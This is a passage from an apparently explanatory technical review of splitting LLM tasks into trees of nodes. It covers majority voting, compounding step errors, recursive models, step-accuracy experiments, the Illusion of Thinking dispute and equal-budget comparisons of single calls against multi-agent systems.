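Larger nodes also increase the compute needed for voting in another way. The figures above counted all wrong answers to a node as one rival, which underestimates how well voting works on large nodes, because different mistakes usually lead to different answers and split the wrong vote. Meyerson and colleagues instead compare the right answer only with the single most likely wrong one. Under this assumption, large nodes needn't be less accurate, but many attempts contribute nothing because each contains some other mistake. The compute needed grows with 1/p^(m − 1), where m is the number of steps per node and p is now the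 accuracy of a single step. By this factor, at 99% step accuracy, voting on 100-step nodes takes about 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single steps, and voting on 1,000-step nodes takes roughly 23,000 times as much. At 99.9% accuracy, 100-step nodes add only about 10%. Voting is therefore practical on much larger nodes when the worker makes few mistakes.

### Where voting makes things worse

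A *hard step* is one that a given model gets wrong far more often than the others. Suppose a model gets one step right with probability p = 0.45 and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues give the voting formula for p above 0.5, but the swapping argument works for any p. Here the vote is right 35% of the time at k = 3 and 12% at k = 10, so a single attempt is more accurate than either. The vote at k = 10 also takes about 76 attempts on average.

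If the root answer depends on this step, root success can't exceed 35% at k = 3, even if the other 999 steps are perfect.

A long vote is a sign that a step is hard, but voting on the worst steps ends quickly. At p = 0.1, the wrong answer wins 99.9% of the time, after fewer than four attempts on average. The right answer wins just as quickly at p = 0.9, so someone who sees only the votes can't tell the two steps apart. In the tram example, the step with p = 0.1 could be one where the worker overlooks the test runs whenever they appear in a footnote.

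Voting can pick the right answer at a step even when fewer than half of the attempts are right, as long as the wrong answers vary. If 45% of attempts are right and the rest split evenly between two mistakes, the right answer still tends to get the most votes. A step is hard to correct by voting when a single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Anchan and Sen prove a general version of this for a simple majority of right over wrong attempts. As the number of votes grows, the failure rate approaches the share of nodes on which the worker is wrong more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is wrong exactly half the time. The two workers from the tram example each get 5% of timetables wrong, so without voting, a tree of ten such nodes succeeds about 60% of the time with either. Voting raises this to nearly 100% for the worker who makes scattered slips, but leaves it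 at about 60% for the one who always misses the footnote.

Measuring how strongly attempts agree doesn't fully show which kind of worker one has. Anchan and Sen consider an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12 between attempts at the same node. If the shared errors come from a common shock, where all attempts occasionally copy a single result, voting can reduce the error rate to 0.7%. Other patterns with the same error rate and correlation can leave it as high as 3.1%. For a ten-node tree, the ceiling on accuracy is 93% in the first case and can be as low as 73% in the second.

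How much a tree gains from a better worker therefore depends on which errors the training removes. Reasoning training may lower the average error mostly by removing scattered slips, which voting would have removed anyway. Or it may make hard steps easier, which helps far more. Raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 on one step raises the success rate of a vote with k = 10 from 12% to 88%. A test that reports only average accuracy over thousands of steps would barely show the improvement.

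### Splitting one choice into several

The formulas so far take the step error as given. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, ask why smaller steps should be easier in the first place. They treat a question as a choice among m possible answers and derive a scaling law for the error:

error ∝ m^(2/q) × T^(−1/q)

T is the number of training examples, and q, the intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. (These are D and d in the paper, but those letters have other meanings above.) More options increase the error for two reasons. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new question is further from the nearest example with the same answer. The options are also closer together, so a small change in the question is more likely to change the right answer.

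A model can instead make several smaller choices in a row, as in the game of twenty questions. If it makes n choices with m options each, it can reach m^n final answers, and its total error is at most the sum of the n smaller errors. Suppose q = 4, so that the error of each choice grows with the square root of m, and there are 4,096 possible answers:

| Number of choices | Options per choice | Relative error |
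|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

Splitting helps a lot at first but then begins to hurt, because every extra choice is another chance to go wrong. The best number of options per choice is e^(q/2), or about 7.4 for q = 4, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the step error. Longer reasoning raises the error if each choice already has fewer options than that. If each choice has more, longer reasoning helps up to an optimal length of (2/q) × ln(number of possible answers), and then stops helping.

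The scaling law is an upper bound and assumes that the options form coherent groups. Nadgir and colleagues tested this assumption with an image classifier. The error followed a power law in the number of categories when they merged or split categories by meaning, but the number of categories made little difference to the error when they grouped the pictures at random.

Nadgir and colleagues' tests on language models are less conclusive. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 to write shorter or longer solutions to mathematics problems, and the error was usually lowest at an intermediate length. They say this doesn't definitively prove that an optimal length exists, and the hardest group of problems showed no clear optimum. Neither model is a reasoning model in the sense used here, so the tests don't show how reinforcement learning moves the optimum. The theory should apply to any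 model that writes a chain of thought, but the idea that reinforcement learning pushes models towards the best length is a hypothesis in the paper. The number of options at each choice is difficult to measure for a real task, because benchmarks don't record every possible path of reasoning. The best number is even harder to calculate, because it requires an estimate of q.

The tree in this theory also differs from a decomposition tree. It contains possible answers, and the model follows only one branch, whereas a decomposition tree needs an answer from every branch. The theory has no separate workers, hand-offs or votes, and it assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps. It offers a reason why some splitting helps and too much hurts, but a designer can't use it to decide where to put the boundary between two nodes.

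### What recursion makes possible

A model may also need to split a task because its context is too small to hold all the work. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that can call itself. Each call opens a fresh context for a subquestion and returns only the answer to the context that made the call. The calls form a decomposition tree in which the same model writes and answers all the subquestions.

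They prove how much such a model can compute if no single context may exceed S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input:

- a single chain of thought can solve only problems that take time up to roughly S²;
- calls nested to a fixed number of levels can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory, which is also the most that any method of summarising within one context can achieve;
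- calls nested without limit can solve problems that take time exponential in S.

The extra power comes from the number of levels. In the proof, the model simulates an ordinary computer. Each context needs only the original input and enough tokens to identify one moment and one memory position. To find what that position holds, the model can query the moment before, and so on back to the start, so no context has to hold the whole history.

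The construction may need exponentially many levels, and it may repeat the same subquestion many times unless the system stores earlier answers. Recursion also can't shrink the input that a worker has to read, so it wouldn't help in the tram example if the risk only shows up when one worker sees both chapters together.

The theorems concern what a suitably built model can compute when every call returns the right answer, and they include no error rate. With an error rate of 0.1% per call and no voting, a tree of 10,000 calls that all have to be right would succeed less than once in 20,000 tries, and the proof allows for exponentially more calls than that. Yang and colleagues don't model this problem, but they point out that a single chain of the same length would also accumulate errors, and that each call discards its working, so false starts inside one node don't clutter the contexts of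 others. A call that reaches a wrong answer still passes that answer to its parent.

They also trained two models to work recursively. One, with 3 billion parameters, learned to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, which had no special training for these puzzles, scored 70%, 55% and 49% with ordinary prompting. The hard puzzles were longer than any in the recursive model's training, so its drop to 64% may be due to unfamiliar material, errors adding up over a longer search, or both.

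In a second, more even comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the same tiny model on Go positions from a 4 × 4 board, using either recursive calls or one long chain of thought. The recursive version reproduced the whole search correctly for 92% of new positions, against 73% for the single chain. On searches longer than those in training, the figures were 39% and 1%. The recursive model never needed more than 54 tokens in context at once, while the single chain needed up to 16,356. On positions like those in training, however, the two reached the correct final verdict at similar rates, 99% and 97%.

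Both models learned from worked examples in which an exact algorithm had split the problem correctly. The experiments show that a model can learn to carry out a good decomposition and that short contexts help. They don't test whether a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length can find a good decomposition on its own.

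## How many steps a reasoning model can carry out in one node

The best size for a node depends on how often the worker gets a single step wrong and how quickly its accuracy falls as the work gets longer. Both are hard to measure on ordinary questions. A worker that reports the wrong slack for the tram timetable may have added badly, misread the chapter or chosen the wrong calculation. Sinha and colleagues therefore designed a task that supplies all the information and the plan, so a wrong answer almost certainly comes from carrying out the steps.

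### A running sum

The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. It then receives some of the words and must add their numbers to a running total. For example, if "doubt" stands for −64 and "alone" for 46, a total of 100 becomes 82 after both words. Each step consists of looking up one word's number and adding it to the total.

In the first test, each turn gave the models one word, and they had to reply with the new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families got the first total right almost every time. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

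The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they added numbers they were given to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They had trouble keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

The second test is closer to what a model does in a single node. Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once, asked for only the final total, and searched for the longest list on which the model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, open models with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could handle only about six words. Reasoning models could handle much longer lists.

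| Worker | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best direct answers | about 6 | 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column comes from solving the compounding formula, p^n = 0.8, for the error rate 1 − p. It is only a rough guide because of the formula's assumptions.

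Sinha and colleagues ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times. A model that got 40 of 50 totals right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the order of Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet is uncertain, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be chance. The four reasoning models in the table date from 2025, so the step counts are more useful for comparing kinds of worker than as a current limit.

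Part of the gain comes from writing out the steps, since ordinary models also got further when prompted to do so. Reinforcement learning seems to add to this. DeepSeek-R1 carried out more than 100 steps, while its non-reasoning counterpart V3 failed at four when it answered directly. R1 had different training and also wrote out its steps, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B give many direct answers at each turn, using about as many tokens as one written chain of reasoning, and took the most common answer. With two words per turn, the vote did much worse than the written chain. This fits the voting formula, because the models nearly always failed at two words per turn when they answered directly.

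These step counts can exceed the reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. For example, 2,176 numbers can be added in 12 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle learn to do such a sum without writing out steps, so they ran a second version in which each word stood for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. Theorists believe that this problem belongs to a larger class than TC⁰, the class that covers direct answers. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and all did substantially better with it. The failure on two matrices isn't very surprising, because a single product takes eight multiplications and four additions as well as the lookups.

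Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed and varied how many came in each turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between, whereas the node-size formula predicts a peak in the middle. All the turns shared one conversation, so the experiment didn't test separate nodes, but it suggests that a designer can't carry over the best node size from one model to another.

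The task is also much simpler than real work. Each step has one right result, only one plan is correct, and the scoring gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. The construction worker in the tram example has to decide which figures in the chapter matter, and the running sum doesn't require that decision.

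### When the history contains mistakes

Accuracy in the one-word-per-turn test fell as the conversation went on, which could have been due to the length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

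Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of planted errors, which is the self-conditioning effect. Larger models lost less accuracy from length alone. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums.

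Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. The experiment didn't separate these two explanations. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason in writing still self-conditioned, but they were trained differently from the Qwen3 models and also kept their earlier reasoning in the history.

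Removing the history also helped models without reasoning training. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, it stayed accurate for longer, and it did better the fewer turns they kept. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

A worker in a decomposition tree sees only one subquestion and no history from other nodes, so it can't pick up a pattern of errors from them. Isolation and reasoning training are therefore partial substitutes. If the Qwen3 result holds more widely, this benefit of trees is smaller for reasoning models than it was for early language models. Asking a model to check its own totals was a weaker remedy. Gemma 3 improved in the early turns and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new errors in the check.

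Something like self-conditioning may also occur outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents. They judged that 48% of the failures on household tasks in a simulated home, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action. They caution that whether a step is correct in these tasks is a matter of judgment.

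A fresh context doesn't help if the worker receives a wrong number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger and number each record. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one past answer by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each new step was correct given the one before, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would count no errors after the planted one, even though every later number was wrong. Repeating the true number before each message fixed the count within two steps in all 20 runs. In a tree, the worker that writes the subquestion would have to supply the true number, which it could do only if that number had already been worked out correctly.

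Cleaning up a history can do harm when the mistake has already had an effect. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on an unfinished task in which another model had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant in a weekly plan, and scored the next few entries that still needed filling in or correcting. A note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of correct entries to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no information. Rewriting the history as if the model had saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, probably in part because the altered history made the entry look finished. The two edits also differed in where the value appeared and who seemed to have supplied it, so the cause isn't certain. A node that only returns an answer can discard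 its working without this risk, but a node that changes files or makes bookings needs to pass on what it did, including its mistakes.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Three months before the running-sum results, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, had suggested that reasoning models could carry out far fewer steps. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. One was the Towers of Hanoi. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

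On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did clearly better. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero for both, though the thinking models reached that point at a larger puzzle size.

Two findings suggested that accumulated slips didn't fully explain the collapse in accuracy. The reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had used only a fraction of their 64,000 tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method into the prompt, for the Towers of Hanoi and for a puzzle with checkers, the models failed at about the same size as before. If this held generally, better instructions wouldn't make a node more reliable once its work was too long.

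Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, disputed what the experiments had measured. A Towers of Hanoi puzzle with n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for roughly 12 disks, and the original study had included larger puzzles. In an informal replication, a model stopped listing moves and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some of the river puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

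In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse still began at seven or eight disks, though by Lawsen's estimate a full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. The first error in such a list typically came around move 40 of 255. Models also usually failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves.

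Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves in the puzzle with 10 disks but failed before move 50 in the one with 12. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the first error should come no earlier in the longer puzzle. Something about the larger puzzle made even the early moves less reliable. There were only 25 attempts at each size, but the pattern is evidence against using a single error rate per step for this kind of node. The implied rates in the table above may therefore not apply to tasks where the worker has more to keep track of.

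Sinha and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so the failure was in execution, not planning. Lawsen's programs support this, since a model that can write the procedure has the plan. Shojaee and colleagues also emphasise that the models couldn't carry out a method they were given, but they count that as a failure of reasoning. They object that writing a program tests something different from working through the moves.

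With these models, a node that has to return 255 moves is unreliable, but one that returns a program for producing them is probably fine, as long as something else can run the program. This difference matters more to someone designing a tree than what the failure is called.

Making the nodes smaller doesn't solve the problem alone, either. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one Hanoi move at a time through a tool, see the resulting position, and prompt itself for the next move. This didn't delay the collapse, and the model's moves were further from optimal on larger puzzles. Meyerson and colleagues' success with single-move nodes may therefore have depended as much on the voting and the strategy in each prompt as on how small the nodes were.

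### Rules that the worker has to infer

In all these tasks, the model received the rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models short records of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally.

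Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On the invented rules, the reasoning models did worse than the non-reasoning models in all four games. For one of the chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models from the same companies were right less than 25% of the time.

The comparison is uneven, partly because the DeepSeek reasoning model tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than V3. For xAI, the study compared Grok-3-Mini, a reasoning model, with the older but full-sized Grok-2. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, for its own answers as well as the other models'. A difference in size doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI's o3 also did badly, but the study can't show how much of the gap is due to reasoning training.

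Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a chain of reasoning approaches an answer. Let u_k be the distance from the right answer after k steps. Then

u_k = (1 − γα) × u_(k−1) − γε

Here α describes how well the question the model generates for itself at this step addresses what is still wrong, ε is random error in answering it, and γ is the weight the model gives to the result. All three can change from step to step. With γ = 0.5 and no random error, the distance halves if the question is well chosen (α = 1), stays the same if it is irrelevant (α = 0), and grows by a quarter if it is misleading (α = −0.5).

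According to the formula, a model can fail in three ways. It can split the problem badly, which makes α low or negative. It can answer a good sub-question wrongly, which adds to ε. Or it can stop at the wrong time, often by continuing after further steps have started to do harm. The first two failures also occur in decomposition trees, when someone writes a poor sub-question or a leaf worker makes a mistake. In a reasoning model they happen inside one node, where no other worker can notice them.

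Jin and colleagues state a theorem that the expected error falls up to some best number of steps and then rises, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the steps are independent and the quality of the questions, the noise and the weight stay the same on average, the expected squared error either keeps falling towards a minimum or keeps rising. For it to fall and then rise, something has to get worse along the way, such as the quality of the later questions. Experiments would have to show whether that happens in real chains. Jin and colleagues did find that they could improve accuracy without retraining by guiding how the models split the problem, answered each part and summed up.

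If the result on hidden rules holds for larger and better-matched models, reasoning training changes which nodes fail as well as how many. Nodes that need a long calculation would become more reliable, but nodes where the worker must spot an unfamiliar pattern in a few examples might become less reliable.

### Newer models and tests made of easy steps

More recent results suggest that long chains are still associated with more errors, although the cause is harder to establish. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of observations, and compares their accuracy with the number of steps in their written reasoning. For short inputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it used two steps and 53.1% when it used eight. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve.

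On the longest inputs, reasoning could make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 27.5% with direct answers and 85.8% with chains of three or four steps, but 33.3% with chains of eight. These figures don't show that the extra steps caused the errors, since difficult questions probably lead to both longer chains and wrong answers. Settling this would require varying the length of the reasoning on the same question.

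Reasoning models may also remain weak at long but simple bookkeeping. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) gave reasoning models tools for checking and solving planning problems and found only modest improvements. They suggest that extra computation while answering may not be enough to overcome errors in counting characters and tracking a long series of simple changes.

A wrong answer to a long problem can come from one step that was too hard or from many easy steps in a row. Some newer tests therefore build long problems out of manageable parts. *R-Horizon* combines problems so that they depend on one another. LongCoT, a benchmark by Motwani and colleagues (2026), uses problems in which each step is manageable on its own.

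Such a test compares a model's score on the whole problem with its accuracy on the parts. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time when it sees them one at a time. If its accuracy per step stays the same in the long version, it should solve the whole problem about 67% of the time. A score near 67% would mean that ordinary errors were adding up, and that separate nodes would help mainly by allowing a vote on each step. If the model scored 20% instead, that would mean the same steps had become harder inside a long chain, and giving each one a fresh context could help even without a vote.

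## One long chain of reasoning against a tree, at equal cost

A tree usually uses more tokens than a single chain of reasoning because it makes several calls, and some of them also read the output of others. If the tree does better, the extra tokens may be the reason. An *equal-budget comparison* rules this out by giving both the same number of tokens. In the largest such test with reasoning models, on short questions that depend on several facts, a single call usually did at least as well as a team of calls. Teams did much better on inputs too long for one context, but those tests did not equalize token use.

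### Short questions with equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one model call with several *multi-agent systems*, in which model calls pass messages to one another. The test questions were multi-hop, meaning they need several facts in a row, like the earlier question about an author's birth year. Some came from the FRAMES collection, and 1,175 were four-fact questions from the MuSiQue collection. The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to recall the facts.

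Each system had a budget of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, which covered its reasoning but not its prompts or final answers. The systems used four reasoning models: Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's output.

The single call got the whole budget. In the sequential system, one call planned the steps, a separate worker did each step with an equal share of the budget, and a last call wrote the answer. The parallel system divided the question into independent subtasks. It comes closest to a decomposition tree, except that its workers also saw the original question. In the debate system, two workers answered and then criticised each other, and in the ensemble, several workers answered alone. A judge then picked one answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question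 set.

| Thinking budget | Single call | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 500 tokens and above, the single call had the highest average. Many of the individual differences could have been due to chance, especially on FRAMES. The clearest gap was for the Llama model on MuSiQue, where at 1,000 tokens the single call got 40.7% right and the parallel subtasks got 31.7%.

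The multi-agent systems caught up under three conditions, none of which provides strong evidence for trees. One was the 100-token budget, which left the models hardly any room to reason. Actual token use was also unequal at that budget. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% in the sequential system and 36.8% in a single call, but Google's software counted 281 thinking tokens for the sequential system and 84 for the single call.

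Multi-call methods also caught up with the single call at large budgets, but the single call usually stopped far below its limit. With 10,000 tokens available for each MuSiQue question, Qwen3 scored 27.1% using 1,462 tokens in a single call and 25.4% using 3,510 on parallel subtasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate beat the single call on MuSiQue by 47.0% to 41.9%, but it used about three times as many thinking tokens. When Tran and Kiela asked the single call to weigh several readings of the question first, its score rose to 45.5%, close enough to debate's 47.0% that the difference may be due to chance. The Gemini token counts are rough, because the reported number could be several times the length of the visible reasoning.

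For the third condition, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 70% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single call's score fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the sequential system's fell only from 22.9% to 22.5%. They conclude that teams become competitive when a model can't use its context well. But they corrupted only the model's own reasoning, not the question, so the experiment didn't test a long or confusing document. Undamaged systems limited to 100 thinking tokens also scored almost the same as the damaged ones, with 20.0% for the single call and 22.0% for the sequential system. Perhaps the damaged and the limited systems both lacked usable reasoning, and the sequential system kept a small lead because its workers also wrote down intermediate answers, which didn't count as thinking.

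The single call and the sequential system mostly failed on the same questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both got the same 714 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions wrong, and the right answer appeared in their reasoning in only about 3% of those cases. Splitting a question doesn't help much when no worker can recall the fact. The single call alone was right on 124 questions, and the sequential system alone on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the sequential workers' reasoning but not in the final answer. Some of those 23 were probably hand-off errors.

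A stronger model didn't give the sequential system an advantage. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue in a single call and 48.9% in sequential steps. These questions are only a sentence or two long, so splitting them barely reduces how much the model has to read. A test like this exposes the errors a tree makes when passing results between nodes, but the tree can gain little from shorter contexts.

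### What the data processing inequality proves

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single chain to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single worker can see, and M a message that somebody writes from C. The data processing inequality then says

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than its source. The same holds for errors. Anyone who has C could write the message M and then treat it exactly as its receiver would, so the lowest possible error rate with C is no higher than the lowest possible one with M.

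In the tram example, C is the construction chapter and M is "two weeks of slack". The chapter contains everything in the message and much more, including the number of digging crews, so an ideal reader would always prefer it.

But the lowest possible error rate assumes a reader who draws every conclusion that C allows, however much computation that takes. Suppose C is a very large number, M is a message listing its prime factors, and the question asks for the smallest factor. M contains no information that wasn't already in C, yet anybody can answer from M, while answering from C could take years. M is useful because whoever wrote it has already done the factoring. A worker in a tree helps the node above it in the same way, by passing up the results of work it has already done.

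The inequality doesn't explain the single call's lead in the experiments either. The last worker in each step-by-step or subtask system saw the messages and the original question, which was the task's entire input. An ideal reader would do equally well there and in a single call, so the theory predicts a tie. The lead must come from how real models use their tokens, or from the instructions, which told the last worker to combine the results without solving the question itself.

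Tran and Kiela accept part of this objection. They note that if a model uses only a degraded version of C, we can no longer tell from the inequality whether that version or the message is more informative. Every real model degrades C to some degree. Anchan and Sen's theorem about single workers is more useful to a designer because it depends on whether accuracy per step falls as the context grows, which can be measured.

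### Coordination, extra samples and extra thinking

A team of calls can beat one call without benefiting from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates three causes of a gain:

- extra samples, where independent calls answer the same question and a fixed rule such as voting combines them;
- extra thinking, where one line of work continues for longer, in one call or several;
- coordination, where a call reads the output of a separate line of work.

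A decomposition tree relies on coordination because the root worker reads answers from several branches. A sequence of calls that each build on the last counts as extra thinking, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies Tran and Kiela's sequential system this way. Tran and Kiela therefore mainly compare two ways to use thinking tokens on one line of work. Their results for parallel subtasks are better evidence about trees.

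In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five workers was right 71.5% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A vote on the five workers' first answers, given before any of them had read the others', was right 74.7% of the time. The gain therefore came from sampling several answers, and the discussion lost some of it.

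That vote must have used fewer resources than the debate, because the debate included the same five answers. This matters under a rule that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes. We can credit coordination with a gain only if the team beats an alternative that used at least as many resources, but we can rule out a gain if an alternative did as well with no more resources.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this approach to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single attempt and the paper also gave a result for voting or a similar method. The team's advantage disappeared against that stronger alternative in 53 of them. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched alternatives, the teams were 4.2 percentage points worse on average. The deficit was 2.8 points for reasoning models and 5.3 points for ordinary ones. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages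 can't show how often coordination helps in general. Most of the systems were also debates or similar arrangements in which several workers answer the same question.

A new experiment in the same paper used Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, on 250 multiple-choice exam questions. Debate among five copies scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but debate clearly made shared errors more common. All five copies ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Workers in a decomposition tree avoid this increase as long as they don't read each other's answers to the same subquestion.

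### What the messages leave out

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a situation like that of the missing digging crew, with a task called Hidden Profile. Five workers had to choose one of four candidates. All five workers saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each worker saw only two of these.

Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 92.5% of the time when a single call saw all the evidence, using 777 tokens. When the evidence was split among workers who debated, accuracy fell to 18.2% and token use rose to 23,604. A vote among workers who never communicated used about as many tokens and scored 1.0%, because the shared criteria misled most of them in the same way. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and a debate in which every message came from a different problem also scored 25%.

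The main loss was at the hand-offs. In 94% of the problems, at least one worker left out one or both of its private criteria, so the others couldn't take that evidence into account.

A small exploratory run suggests that a reasoning model can have the same problem more severely. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all 50 problems with the full evidence and none with split evidence. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning, which the other workers didn't see. This was one small model on an artificial task, and a better prompt might have fixed much of the problem. Still, a worker can reason well inside its node and pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Reasoning training could therefore reduce errors inside nodes but leave hand-off errors unchanged or even make them more common.

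A tree's designer can have the root worker request the evidence directly. If it requests the number of digging crews that each leaf's chapter assumes, the two answers reveal the conflict. But the root worker must first identify crew numbers as potentially relevant. In Hidden Profile, the conflict was easy to resolve once all the information was in one place, so a single chain that could read all of it had a large advantage.

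### What the messages cost to read

Longer messages lose less evidence, but they use up room in the receiver's context. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe this trade-off for debates in which reading and thinking share one window of W tokens. With n workers, each reads n − 1 messages of about m tokens, which leaves

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens for thinking, where q is the length of the question and c a small fixed overhead. Accuracy as a function of g follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero until there is enough room for a typical solution, rises steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling:

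accuracy = ceiling × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here g₀ is the number of tokens at which a worker reaches half its ceiling, and κ sets how steep the rise is.

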